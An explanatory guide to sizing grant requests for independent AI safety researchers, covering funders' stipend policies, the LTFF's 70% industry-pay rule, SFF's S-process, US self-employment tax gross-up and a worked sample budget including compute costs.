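# Asking for enough: how to size a grant request for AI safety work

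## What funders have said about asking for too little

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Companies, universities and non-profit institutes do much of it, as do independent researchers, who have no employer and usually live on grants. These grants come from charitable funds, where grantmakers assess applications and decide or recommend who gets funded.

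Funders have said less than one might expect about under-asking, which means requesting less than a project will cost once the budget includes fair pay for whoever does the work. Most of the warnings come from individuals speaking for themselves. A grant applicant has to budget for their own pay as well as the project's other expenses. Employees seldom have to work this out, because their employer has a pay scale, pays its share of the tax and buys the laptop. The applicant's pay is called a stipend, and it goes directly to the researcher without an employer's benefits or tax withholding.

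### The funders

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place for an individual to apply. It was part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds tied to the effective altruism movement, and made many small grants, mostly for AI safety. In *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), a public question session held that December, fund manager Oliver Habryka said the LTFF filled a gap because Open Philanthropy, then the field's one large funder, very rarely made grants under about $300,000, and many donors disliked giving to individuals. From March 2022 to March 2023, the LTFF received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, or roughly $35,000 each.

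Those figures are now historical, because the fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back (*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*). About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) puts the LTFF's lifetime total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million. The new fund, which Lowe Lundin heads, accepts applications from individuals at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives its typical grant size as $10,000 to $150,000. What LTFF managers said about stipends therefore reflects the experience of grantmakers but is no longer the policy of an open fund, though the LTFF's former lead, Caleb Parikh, advises the new one.

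The other funder an applicant will meet is Coefficient Giving, which is much larger than the LTFF and was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Both names are still in use, and the same call for applications, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, appears online under each. In a second public question session, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), one respondent guessed that Open Philanthropy made about as many grants in this area as the LTFF, but that its grants were 10 to 20 times the size.

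Coefficient Giving makes smaller grants to individuals, mainly through the programme described in its *Career development and transition funding*. The programme pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration, for people at any career stage. One of its examples is a former senior machine-learning engineer who wants six months to study and look into careers in AI risk. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a CV, transcripts, and an approximate budget of no more than half a page. Grantees must report any other income they receive during the grant period, and Coefficient Giving may change the amount as a result. In May 2026 it began a several-week period of assessing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has its own transition grants. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* still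 lists the programme as open to applicants.

### How a grant differs from a salary

In 2023, at the request of its lawyers, the LTFF published an explanation of its stipend levels by Parikh, then project lead of EA Funds. He wrote that a grant came with no health insurance, office or operations support, and often offered less financial security than a full-time job. Grantees often had to cover their operating costs from the grant, as well as their rent and food.

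Tax is easier to miss. Julia Wise's *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses* explains that self-employed people make both the employer's and the employee's contributions, so their tax bill will probably be a good deal higher than an employee's. A commenter in the 2020 session, working from US rules and their own income, found that the total payroll tax is about the same whether an employer and employee split it or a self-employed person pays it all. But an employer pays its share on top of an $80,000 salary, while someone on an $80,000 stipend has to pay both shares out of the stipend. An applicant who copies a salary from a job advertisement into a budget will therefore take home less than they would in that job.

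Grantees also have no employer to give them paid leave if they fall ill or have a child, so Wise suggests looking into short-term disability insurance.

Grantees who run out of money may not get a renewal quickly, or at all. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher and LTFF manager, said in 2020 that the fund was happy to renew grants for people making strong progress, but that the bar tended to be higher than for a first grant, because the fund deliberately backed long shots and did not want to keep funding those that had clearly failed. Decisions could also be slow. In September 2023 Zhang said the wait was about a month at the median and two months on average, and called this "obviously very bad". The fund was short of money that summer and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared its bar. One person who had applied at the end of April reported hearing nothing for four months,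 despite sending two emails. Grantees don't have the protection of a notice period, as some employees do, so they depend on their runway, the time they can keep going on the money in hand.

### Why the LTFF's stipends looked large

Parikh acknowledged that some of the fund's grants might seem large compared with much of the non-profit sector. The grants the fund listed for late 2022 and early 2023 varied widely, and included $220,000 for a year of technical research, $80,000 for a year of full-time alignment research, and $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research in Buenos Aires. These are the amounts awarded, which may differ from the amounts requested, and living costs explain part of the variation.

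One reader, whose organisation provides health care in rural Uganda, wrote that it was hard to reconcile spending $100,000 on one person's six months of AI safety work with the 50,000 or more patients the same money could treat. The comment was friendly, and the reader accepted that people in effective altruism could reasonably back different causes. Still, an applicant who takes the comparison seriously, as many in the movement do, will feel some pull towards asking for less.

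Parikh replied that he expected smaller grants to push some of the people the fund wanted into other jobs. Many grantees could easily work in big technology companies or finance, he wrote, and some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. He added that the fund generally expected full-time work, at about the intensity of a job in an AI safety organisation, and thought its grants were probably lower than what such organisations paid.

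The strength of this argument depends on how many people would really leave. The fund loses the research if a low stipend leads the researcher to take an industry job, but if they would have done the work for two-thirds of the stipend, the fund can spend the difference on somebody else. Parikh said "some" without giving a number, and his comparison with pay at AI safety organisations was an impression. The argument is also weaker for applicants with no well-paid alternative, which the fund recognised in practice by tying its usual stipend to roughly 70% of what the person could earn in industry. These comments show that the people running the fund saw pay as part of what made the work possible, but they aren't advice to ask for more.

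### Official statements about pay

The clearest official encouragement comes from Coefficient Giving, in a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of September 2026, Coefficient Giving said that founders could pay themselves and their teams competitive salaries. It considers talent the most important constraint on impact. It wants budgets that "pay founders properly so you can focus on the work" and that let a new organisation compete for good staff. It asks people who hesitate mainly because of pay to get in touch anyway, since the problem is usually solvable.

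The call covers only work that directly reduces catastrophic risks from AI. The smallest awards, which Coefficient Giving calls pre-seed funding, run from $200,000 to $2 million, usually as research or planning grants lasting 9 to 18 months. Individuals can receive one before they have set up a legal entity. But the money is for developing an idea and building a team, and Coefficient Giving tells people who are not ready to commit considerable time over the coming years to consider something else. A person who wants $60,000 to study interpretability for a year is not a founder in this sense and belongs in the career development programme. The page for that programme has no matching sentence about proper pay and instead emphasises need. Coefficient Giving wants to fund people who cannot find enough money elsewhere, and may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support from another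 source.

Timing probably matters as well. Funders in 2026 expect a great deal of new money. Lundin cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, and argues that the shortage is of organisations able to use it. A funder who believes that has more reason to attract founders than to trim their salaries. The LTFF was in a different position in mid-2023, when 40% of its fundable grants were on hold.

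### Personal advice

Wise's post on living expenses gives the most even-handed warning, that some applicants tend to ask for more than makes sense, "while others will be too frugal", so different people need different advice. Wise, a longtime staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote the post as general guidance, not as any fund's policy. It seems to date from around 2022, judging by a reader's remark about used-car prices. Most of it lists costs that newcomers forget, and such a checklist can keep applicants from asking for too little by oversight. One commenter, for example, had recently applied for funding based on their average monthly spending over half a year and had left out tax.

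Under-asking out of modesty is harder to fix, and two LTFF managers addressed it in the 2020 session. Gleave wanted more applications from people already doing valuable work on poor pay, and encouraged them to apply even if they doubted they would succeed, because "a lot of people underestimate how much their time is worth". His rule of thumb was that if he would happily fund someone at $Y a year to do a piece of work independently, and an employer pays them $X to do it, he should be willing to pay the difference, $Y − $X, provided the person has a good plan for the money. By that rule, a researcher he would fund at $90,000 who earns $60,000 at a university could ask for $30,000. He thought a comfortable home office, a cleaner or enough savings to stop worrying could all be good ways to increase a person's output, but noted that needs vary and that some people work happily from a laptop in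 bed.

Asya Bergal, who later chaired the fund, was blunter, writing that many altruistic people, herself included, are "irrationally frugal". She felt odd asking for money for a slightly better desk or an assistant, but endorsed other people doing so and would be happy to fund them. Both managers made their comments when the fund held only about $315,000. But Gleave labelled his answer a personal take, and Bergal was discussing how to spend more on making researchers effective, so neither was describing how the fund scored a budget.

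A commenter under Wise's post, who was not speaking for a funder, passed on a "hot take" that asking for more can make a grantee feel like an employee instead of a volunteer, and so take the work more seriously. The commenter was not sure they believed it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and tells applicants to ask for a lot.

### Does a low request count against an applicant?

Nobody at the LTFF said in either public session that a modest budget lowers an applicant's chances. The 2020 discussion covers people who undervalue their time and people who are too shy to apply at all. Coefficient Giving tells founders that they may pay themselves properly, but it does not say in its founder FAQ or on its career programme page that asking for too little hurts an application.

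Applicants seem to suspect that asking for less improves their chances. As of January 2026, the frequently asked questions on EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* included whether a lower amount makes funding more likely. Elsewhere, EA Funds has told applicants to request whatever amount and duration make the most sense for the project and to explain their reasoning.

When LTFF managers discussed the size of stipend requests in 2023, the problem was high requests. Zhang listed unusually large stipend requests among the things the managers disagreed about, even when the application was better than average. They disagreed about whether to approve such grants at all and about which principle should set pay: the expected value of the work, fairness between grantees, equal sacrifice by grantee and grantmaker, or the customs of the applicant's field. Graduate students were a difficult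 case because the fund's normal rule would pay them far more than their classmates, while academic custom would pay them much less than other grantees whose work might matter less.

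## How the amount requested affects the decision and the award

The average request to the LTFF rose from about $50,000 in April 2019 to about $80,000 in early 2021, and the median doubled to about $50,000, according to Asya Bergal's *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (2021). Some applicants had bigger projects or wanted longer grants, but individuals were also asking for noticeably more pay per year. The fund had no settled policy on individual pay, and Bergal expected it to work on a more standard one before its next round.

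### The LTFF's 70% rule

Parikh's explanation of stipends describes a rule of thumb that the fund was using by 2023. Managers used it especially for new and unproven grantees, and only after deciding that an applicant was worth funding. The manager estimated what the applicant would earn in industry for similar work, in the place where they planned to work, and took about 70% of that figure. If the request was close to this benchmark, the manager granted the amount requested. If it was far off, the manager considered adjusting the grant up or down, based on factors like the applicant's track record. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount.

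Take someone who could earn $150,000 in industry, which makes the benchmark $105,000. A request for $45,000 is less than half of that, so the manager might consider raising it. But Parikh added that managers were more likely to cut a request they thought too high than to raise one they thought too low. He didn't say how often either happened. Still, an applicant who overshot by $60,000 and asked for $165,000 had a better chance of ending up near $105,000 than one who undershot by $60,000. (The first applicant also ran a risk, since the managers disagreed about whether to fund unusually expensive people at all.)

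Small shortfalls are easier to miss. If the same person had asked for $95,000, the manager would probably have seen no significant difference and granted $95,000. The procedure had no step for adding the other $10,000.

The fund made some very small grants. Its list for 2022 and early 2023 includes $7,645 for a 12-month stipend to research the assumptions behind work on AI alignment and forecasting, and $30,000 for 18 months of independent alignment research and study. Several one-year research stipends on the same list are between $80,000 and $120,000. Part-time work or other income could explain some of the low figures, but the fund didn't raise every stipend to a standard amount.

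Much also depended on which job the manager used for comparison. One reader asked why the fund compared its grantees with industry when so many of them did academic research. Another replied that prestige and tenure are part of a professor's compensation, and the LTFF could not offer them. A postdoc who based a budget on a university salary could therefore request far less than the fund's figure without realising it. Habryka wanted a benchmark that applicants could work out for themselves, without much back and forth. He also thought self-employed people should generally get 20–40% more than employees to cover their extra costs. Parikh's steps don't include that adjustment, so an applicant could not count on a manager to add it.

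Neither *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* nor *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* sets a formula to replace the 70% rule. Habryka already had doubts about the rule in 2023. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors, he thought it plausible that the LTFF should cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talent. Parikh and Habryka, who both applied the rule, still assess applications elsewhere. Applicants can use 70% of industry pay as a guess at what experienced grantmakers consider normal, but no funder is bound by it.

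### How the S-process turns a request into an award

The LTFF's pay procedure began after a manager had decided to fund someone, whereas the S-process, used by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), settles the decision and the amount together. According to SFF (2023), several assessors called recommenders each state how much good the next dollar given to each applicant would do. Software then lets the recommenders take turns giving money to whichever applicant they value most at that point. The main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

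Mowshowitz was a recommender in 2021, when the process distributed $9.6 million. For each applicant, he entered the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature between those two points. The value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line unless a recommender changed the curvature.

The effect on awards follows from a little algebra. Call the value of the first dollar v0 and the last useful dollar L. Once an applicant has received x dollars, the next one is worth v0(1 − x/L). The money stops when this value falls to a cutoff t, because the recommender's next dollar does more good elsewhere. Setting v0(1 − x/L) equal to t and solving for x gives

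award = L(1 − t/v0).

Suppose t is 40% of v0. An applicant with L = $100,000 gets $60,000, and one with L = $200,000 gets $120,000, even if the recommender thinks equally well of both projects. To get $100,000, an applicant needs an L of about $167,000.

The recommender chooses L, but the request anchors the choice. It is hard to enter $200,000 for someone who has described only $100,000 of work. This is why Mowshowitz, after that round, advised applicants to ask for a lot of money and to have a credible account of how they would spend it. The account matters because an implausible request could lower the recommender's opinion of the whole project. In the example above, though, v0 would have to fall by more than two-fifths before the $200,000 applicant did no better than the $100,000 one.

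Mowshowitz accepted that asking for less makes an applicant more likely to get the full amount, and more likely to get anything at all. His advice was about the expected size of the award, but someone who needs a grant to pay next month's rent may reasonably care more about the chance of getting one.

The 2021 round was also unusual. Mowshowitz thought it had more money than good applicants, and that any one recommender given the whole sum would have returned a substantial part of it. If so, a large request left only slightly less money for other applicants. The applicants were also mostly organisations. Survival and Flourishing Fund rules for 2026 still exclude independent researchers unless they have a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that receives and administers the money for them.

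Three years after giving that advice, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) described in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* how many organisations had asked for far more than they had ever spent. He went through the applications specifically to judge whether each request was a reasonable size, and tried to reward the modest ones. He also considered whether applicants wanted full or partial funding, how long the money was meant to last, and whether they planned to grow faster than is usually wise.

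The software had also changed, so recommenders could enter value in segments instead of drawing one smooth decline. If a recommender values the first $100,000 at v0 per dollar and everything after that at a tenth of v0, then with the cutoff at 40% of v0, the applicant gets $100,000 whether they asked for $100,000 or $500,000. An applicant who honestly asks for $100,000 can now get all of it, whereas the straight line would have cut the award to $60,000. Segments help much less when someone needs $100,000 but asks for $45,000, because the recommender would have to notice the gap and fill it.

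Mowshowitz guessed that asking for more still helped on the margin, though less than before, and said that it "definitely actively backfired with at least one recommender". This is one participant's guess about a round with 12 recommenders. It supports asking for a project's full cost, and perhaps describing what a bit more money would do, much more than it supports doubling the figure in the hope of a larger award.

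This now matters more to independent researchers because a new platform that runs a version of the S-process accepts individuals. Habryka (2026) announced it in *Lightcone Commons*, with about $20 million expected in its first round and the LTFF among the funders. Applicants have to describe what they would do with the money, but Habryka sets no pay formula. If one funder wants to support a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. The funder willing to give the most therefore determines the final amount, and an applicant who describes only $45,000 of spending leaves that funder nothing more to fund.

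The surplus of 2021 is gone, at least from Mowshowitz's perspective. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, wrote that the core of SFF's process had stayed the same, but that he would happily have seen his choices in the 2026 round get vastly more money than the round had to give. When money is short, the cutoff rises, and every applicant on a straight line gets a smaller share of L. A padded request may then leave a good project unfunded.

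### Whether a low request looks like poor planning

A grantmaker can learn about the applicant from a budget, as well as the price of the work. If an application for a year of experiments on language models has a single budget line of $45,000, with nothing for tax or computing, a reader could fairly wonder whether the applicant has worked out what the experiments involve. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz wrote that even a vague sentence of concern about competence could seriously damage an application.

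The problem is mostly the missing budget lines. The same $45,000 would look quite different if the applicant explained that they live cheaply, have already set money aside for tax and can use a university's machines for free, because the low total would then be the result of planning.

A low total by itself is evidence of careless planning only if careless applicants under-ask more often than careful ones. If they do so twice as often, a low request doubles the odds that the applicant is careless. But in the 2020 question session, Gleave and Bergal thought plenty of capable people undervalued their time or were too frugal. A manager who agrees with them will expect low requests from careful applicants too, and will learn little about an applicant's planning from a low total.

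Recommenders may not have time to look for missing costs. SFF asks them for about 30 hours, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, and the 2026 round had more than 200 applications. Spending all 30 hours reading would leave less than nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz spends much more time than that and still feels he has too little. A hurried reader may well overlook a missing tax line, and is even less likely to work out the right figure and add it.

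The claim that under-asking signals poor planning is plausible when the budget is incomplete, but weak when the total is merely low. The one recommender who has described in detail how they adjusted for request size favored modest requests.

Some people go further and treat low pay as a sign of commitment. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer argued that high salaries would attract people who cared less about doing good, and that their decisions would gradually move organisations away from their goals. The writer worried about salaries of $150,000 or more, or above 120% of the market rate, but said organisations should not pay low salaries either. One suggestion was to pay 60% of a $200,000 market salary, or $120,000. A researcher who could earn $150,000 and asks for $45,000 is requesting 30% of their market salary, well below anything the writer recommended.

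A critic in the same debate replied that commitment and willingness to take less money often don't go together. Many people in the wider charity world accept low pay without caring much about which projects do the most good, while some very committed people won't take a big cut. The critic cited research led by Lucius Caviola on the general population, which found only a weak correlation, about 0.24, between willingness to give to others and a preference for the most effective ways of helping. One trait therefore accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in the other. Another participant considered 0.24 a decent size for a personality study, but warned that the researchers had picked survey questions partly for how well they predicted interest in effective altruism, which could have pushed the figure either way. A related measure gave a correlation of 0.39, or about 15% of the variation. Neither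 correlation was measured by offering people jobs at different salaries.

One commenter pointed out that as effective altruism becomes better known, people can more easily learn to talk like its supporters, so accepting less money might be useful independent evidence that an applicant is sincere. Unlike talk, accepting less costs the applicant something. But people with savings or a well-paid partner can most easily afford it, so a grantmaker who rewards it will partly be rewarding wealth. An applicant who accepts 70% of industry pay has already given up a good deal of money.

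### Cheaper grants and more research

The simplest objection to asking for more is that the extra money could pay for another researcher. An estimate of the LTFF's funding needs put ten person-years of work at roughly $1 million. At $45,000 per person-year, the same amount would pay for 22.

LTFF managers weighed costs against benefits, but usually without explicit estimates. One guessed that managers made such estimates for 5–20% of grants. Another described a habit of comparing each application with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If an application cost X times as much as the breakeven grant, the manager asked whether X breakeven grants would do more good.

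Suppose the breakeven grant costs $30,000. If the applicant requests $45,000, the manager compares two grants like the applicant's with three breakeven ones. At $105,000, the comparison is two against seven. The more expensive application has to be much better to win, so a lower request improves the odds under this method. The fund's scoring also favored lower requests. The manager in charge of an application weighed its cost along with its benefits and drawbacks, then scored it from −5 to +5. Others could add scores. In 2023 the average had to pass 2.9, up from earlier thresholds of 2.0 to 2.5, and the amount requested could decide whether a borderline application passed.

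Some projects, however, would be rejected even with a smaller budget. In 2021 a commenter suggested to Bergal that rejecting someone who asks for a given hourly wage means valuing their work at less than that wage. Bergal answered that many rejected applicants could do good work on a different project, but that small changes to their original proposals usually wouldn't be enough. She also thought weak research could harm a young field by making it look amateurish and putting off capable people.

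The comparison also assumes that the smaller grant funds the same research. If a funder cares only about research per dollar, a $45,000 grant is better than a $105,000 one as long as it produces more than 43% as much research. Someone who can work for a full year on $45,000 will easily exceed that. Someone whose costs are $105,000 a year could work for only about five months on $45,000, and five months of work on a year-long project may be worth much less than five-twelfths of the completed project.

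The value of the savings depends on what else the funder could buy. SFF's recommenders in 2021 were struggling to find enough good applicants, so an extra $60,000 might well have gone back to the funder unspent. At the LTFF in mid-2023, when money was short, $60,000 could have paid for another project.

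## How to build the budget: pay, tax, insurance, equipment and compute

A budget is easiest to defend when every figure comes from a bill, a quote or a calculation that a grantmaker can repeat. Take a single researcher in the United States who plans twelve months of experiments on language models, starting in January 2027. The researcher works out personal pay first, then the tax on it, then the cost of the project.

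### Living costs

Bank statements are the best place to start when estimating living expenses. The commenter on *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses* who forgot about tax had used a six-month mean, and later wondered whether the median would have been better. Suppose a researcher spent $4,000 in each of five months and $7,000 in a month when the car broke down. The mean is $4,500 a month, or $54,000 a year, and the median is $4,000, or $48,000. If a month like that happens twice a year, a budget based on the median is $6,000 short, so the mean is usually safer. The median makes more sense when the expensive month was a one-off, such as a move to another city.

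Past spending leaves out costs that are about to start, and Wise's list in the same post helps to catch them. In the US, young adults lose cover under their parents' health insurance at 26. Applicants may also have student loans to repay, or need private care that neither an insurer nor a national health system pays for. Wise also tells applicants to budget for medical bills and car repairs, though a six-month mean may already include some of these. Short-term disability insurance provides an income for roughly one to six months of illness, surgery or childbirth. Most policies cover pregnancy only if they began before it did, and most won't pay for pregnancy-related leave in the first 9 or 12 months, so anyone planning a baby has to buy early.

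One reader advised people moving to the US to set aside $5,000 to $10,000 for a used car. Wise had lived in the suburbs of Philadelphia and Boston without owning a car until age 36, and didn't think the need was obvious enough to add to the list. Wise suggested asking people in the area whether they manage without one. The list also leaves out retirement saving, though a grantee has to fund it without the contributions an employer would often make.

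The researcher in the example has no loans and budgets $600 a month for health insurance, or $7,200 a year. That premium is an assumption, and a real applicant should replace it with a quote, since prices vary with age, state and plan. The researcher needs $61,200 after tax to cover living costs and insurance.

### What similar work pays

Living costs set only the minimum to request. For a frugal person, that minimum may be far below what the work is worth, so the applicant also needs to know what others are paid for it.

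Anthropic runs a fellowship for outside researchers. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week in the US, £2,310 in the UK or C$4,300 in Canada, plus benefits. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the four-month total at a little more than $65,000. A full year at the US rate would be $200,200, but the programme doesn't last a year, and an AI company looking for future employees may have reasons to pay more than a charity would.

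LTFF stipends were much lower. The fund's list of grants from November 2022 to April 2023 includes 15 six-month stipends for individuals. They range from $6,000 to $69,940, with a median of $26,150, or $52,300 a year. These figures are now more than three years old, and the recipients ranged from beginners to experienced people, in both expensive and cheap cities. One person received $65,000 for six months to move into technical safety work, and another received $14,136 for six months of study in mathematics, machine learning and alignment. An applicant should use only grants to people of similar seniority in similar places as a guide.

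Academic pay is a third possible comparison. In the discussion of the LTFF's April 2023 grants report, the reader who questioned the use of industry pay pointed to the University of California's salary scale. Others thought the scale was misleading for this field. One found a computer science professor at Berkeley who made more than $300,000, before any outside consulting, and another found a second-year assistant professor who made about $150,000. The scale also covers ten campuses, most of them in cheaper places than Berkeley. But an LTFF manager accepted that most grantees were somewhere between graduate student and early professor, so famous professors' pay is a poor guide.

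Two salaries from a public database are limited evidence, but they show that "academic pay" in computer science can mean very different amounts, and that an assistant professor may earn more than the fund's usual stipend for someone who could earn $150,000 in industry. An industry salary is the better comparison for an applicant who could realistically take an industry job. For a graduate student who intends to stay in academia, a postdoc or junior faculty salary in the same department is easier to justify. In both cases, the budget should name the job used for the comparison so that the grantmaker can correct a bad one.

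### Grossing up for tax

The salaries above are before tax, and the $61,200 is after it. If a stipend of G loses a fraction t in tax, the researcher keeps G(1 − t). Setting that equal to the take-home need gives the gross-up formula:

request = take-home need / (1 − tax rate).

At a tax rate of 25%, the researcher needs $61,200 / 0.75 = $81,600 before tax. Adding 25% to the $61,200 gives only $76,500, which leaves $57,375 after tax. Small omissions also grow, so forgetting a personal bill of $100 a month makes the request $1,600 too low.

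Whether 25% is the right rate depends largely on payroll contributions. According to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*, an employee in 2026 pays 6.2% of wages towards Social Security, which covers pensions and disability, and 1.45% towards Medicare, which covers hospital care. The employer pays the same amount, and a self-employed person pays both shares, 15.3% in all. The Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of earnings, but few stipends reach that. According to *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)*, a guide from the US tax agency (IRS), self-employed people can subtract the employer's half of this tax and the cost of their health insurance before working out their income tax.

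The IRS (2026) announced its 2027 tax adjustments in November. The calculation below shows the federal tax bill on $81,600, using the brackets and standard deduction in Newsroom America's *IRS Announces 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (2026).

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Self-employment tax: 15.3% of 92.35% of the stipend | $11,530 |
| Taxable income: $81,600 less half of that tax ($5,765), health insurance ($7,200) and the standard deduction ($16,600) | $52,035 |
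| Income tax: 10% of the first $12,800, 12% up to $52,025, 22% of the last $10 | $5,989 |
| Total federal tax | $17,519 |

The 92.35% is what remains after the tax form subtracts 7.65%, the employer's share. Federal tax takes 21.5% of the stipend, so an allowance of 25% leaves about 3.5% of the stipend, or about $2,900, for state income tax. In a state with no income tax, a stipend of about $77,700 would be enough. Under the 2026 brackets (IRS, 2025), the tax bill would be about $280 higher.

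The 25% rate is too low for higher pay. Someone who needs $80,000 to live on and the same insurance would divide $87,200 by 0.75 and ask for about $116,300. Federal tax alone on that is about $29,500, or 25.4%, which leaves nothing for state tax. At this level, federal tax takes about 35 cents of each extra dollar of stipend. An applicant who changes the pay line therefore has to recalculate the tax.

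Not every research grant counts as self-employment income in the US, and the grant's terms help determine whether it does. If the $81,600 were taxable income but free of self-employment tax, the federal bill would fall to about $8,800. Some self-employed people can also deduct part of their business income, which the table leaves out. One grantee who used this deduction found that it helped, but not nearly enough to make up for the missing employer contributions. An hour with an accountant before applying is probably worth paying for.

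Other countries may not tax the grant. A researcher in Brazil asked a tax lawyer about an LTFF grant, and the lawyer concluded that it was exempt because the money had to be spent on research but did not pay for services to the fund. Another member of the same online forum reported a similar exemption in Sweden, provided that the funder pays in one lump sum. In the UK, a grantee of a sister fund filed as self-employed. These are individual experiences, mostly from several years ago, but copying an American tax line into a Brazilian budget could overstate the need by a quarter of the stipend. Funders generally leave tax to the applicant. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, a 2026 call for proposals from a non-profit that funds AI safety and science, makes applicants responsible for their own tax, whatever their country. Coefficient Giving's FAQ for individual grantees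 covers tax forms and payment timing.

US grantees may also have to pay estimated tax every quarter. In the example, that means putting aside $5,100 each time.

### Equipment, travel and compute

It is normal to ask for conference travel, equipment and computing along with a stipend. The researcher allows $2,500 for a laptop and a desk, and $3,500 for travel to two conferences. Both figures are assumptions, which a real applicant can replace with actual prices in a few minutes.

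Compute, meaning rented processing power, takes more thought. Most of the cost is for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Researchers who study a company's closed model also pay to use it through an API, a connection that lets their own programs send it questions. The calculation is:

compute = runs × GPU-hours per run × price per GPU-hour + API fees.

The number of GPU-hours per run is the hardest figure to estimate, so it helps to time a small version of the experiment first. BlueDot tells participants in its technical project course to make a rough estimate before applying for compute money, and recommends using a language model for the arithmetic. Participants can start with experiments small enough to run on the free GPU in Google Colab, an online programming service.

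Prices for the same chip vary a good deal. In mid-2026, Runpod rented one version of Nvidia's H100 for $2.89 an hour on its Secure Cloud and a faster version for $4.39, with prices on its Community Cloud starting at $1.99 and $2.69. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that completed rentals in October averaged $2.74 an hour on an index that gives more weight to large customers, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. Someone renting a few GPUs at a time will probably pay closer to the advertised price. The index had also risen 4.6% in 30 days, so a quote from the spring may be too low by the time the grant arrives.

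Suppose the project needs 100 successful runs of 20 GPU-hours each. At $3.53 an hour, that costs $7,060. But some runs will crash, or finish and turn out to have a bug. If one in six fails, getting 100 good runs takes 120 attempts, which cost $8,472. API fees depend on the number of questions, the length of the questions and answers, and the model's price. If those fees are $1,500, the compute total is $9,972, or about $10,000. The 120 runs would cost $10,536 at Runpod's highest price and $4,776 at its lowest, so the budget should name the chip and the hourly price used.

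A compute budget of $10,000 a year is small by the standards of AI companies. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for compute, enough to keep almost six H100 GPUs running day and night at the advertised price. An applicant who wants to repeat a fellow's experiments on the smaller budget should check that it covers the necessary runs before promising anything.

Credits or a separate grant can sometimes replace cash. BlueDot expects to give its course participants $50 to $100 for first experiments and up to $500 once they have promising results. It reimburses them, so they need the money up front, and it won't cover laptops or their time. Coefficient Giving's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research offered much larger sums. It let applicants ask for research expenses alone, such as API and cloud costs, and the funder expected to decide some of those requests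 faster. That call has closed, but the arrangement suits a researcher who already has a salary. Credits also avoid some tax trouble because the money never passes through the researcher's bank account. An applicant should take compute out of the cash request only after getting written confirmation of the credits.

### The whole budget on half a page

Equipment, compute and travel add up to $16,000. The researcher adds 10%, or $1,600, for price rises and things nobody thought of. Pay gets no contingency, because the six-month mean already includes a car breakdown. The budget then looks like this:

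| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Living costs | $4,500 × 12 months | $54,000 |
| Health insurance | $600 × 12 months | $7,200 |
| Tax | 25% of an $81,600 stipend | $20,400 |
| Equipment | Laptop and desk | $2,500 |
| Compute | 120 runs × 20 H100-hours × $3.53, plus $1,500 API fees | $10,000 |
| Travel | Two conferences | $3,500 |
| Contingency | 10% of equipment, compute and travel | $1,600 |
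| **Total** | | **$99,200** |

The researcher can check the pay line against the market. A stipend of $81,600 is 70% of an industry salary of about $116,600. If the researcher could earn $150,000, the stipend under the LTFF's old rule of thumb would have been $105,000, and the same project would cost $122,600. The $99,200 budget covers what this person needs to get through the year, but fair pay may well be higher. Someone who would leave for industry at $81,600 should ask for the larger sum, or make a tiered request that explains both amounts.

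The total also assumes that the researcher can deduct the $17,600 of project money, including the contingency, in the year it arrives. That may not happen if the funder pays everything at once, as Foresight typically does. Suppose the full grant arrived late in 2027 and the researcher bought the laptop, compute and travel in 2028. The $17,600 would count as income in 2027 with no expenses to offset it, adding about $6,100 to that year's federal tax. The deductions in 2028 would help only if the researcher had enough income that year. One American grantee who received 26 months of pay in a single calendar year avoided a huge tax bill through accrual accounting, which counts income when a person earns it instead of when the money arrives. A simpler approach is to ask the funder to pay in the year the work happens. In some countries, people who receive a grant privately can't deduct expenses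 at all, so they need to request extra money to cover tax on the project costs as well as the stipend.

Coefficient Giving's career programme allows half a page for an approximate budget. That is enough for seven lines and a total, followed by two or three sentences giving the start date, the state and tax rate, the comparison salary and any other income the applicant expects. Other income matters because the programme may change a grant when other money comes in. The 250-word proposal is a better place to explain why the experiments are worth doing, and it also has to connect them to a career. One of the programme's own examples is a recent physics PhD graduate who spends six months studying machine learning and working on interpretability projects. An applicant like that might need only a few hundred dollars of compute, and should reduce the compute line to match.

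Foresight asks successful applicants for an itemized budget and a project plan, so it helps to keep the full spreadsheet even when a form has room only for the summary. Foresight also covers overhead of up to 10% of direct research costs, if that overhead directly supports the funded work. An accountant's fee might count as overhead, but a reserve for failed runs belongs under compute, where the reader can see what it is for.

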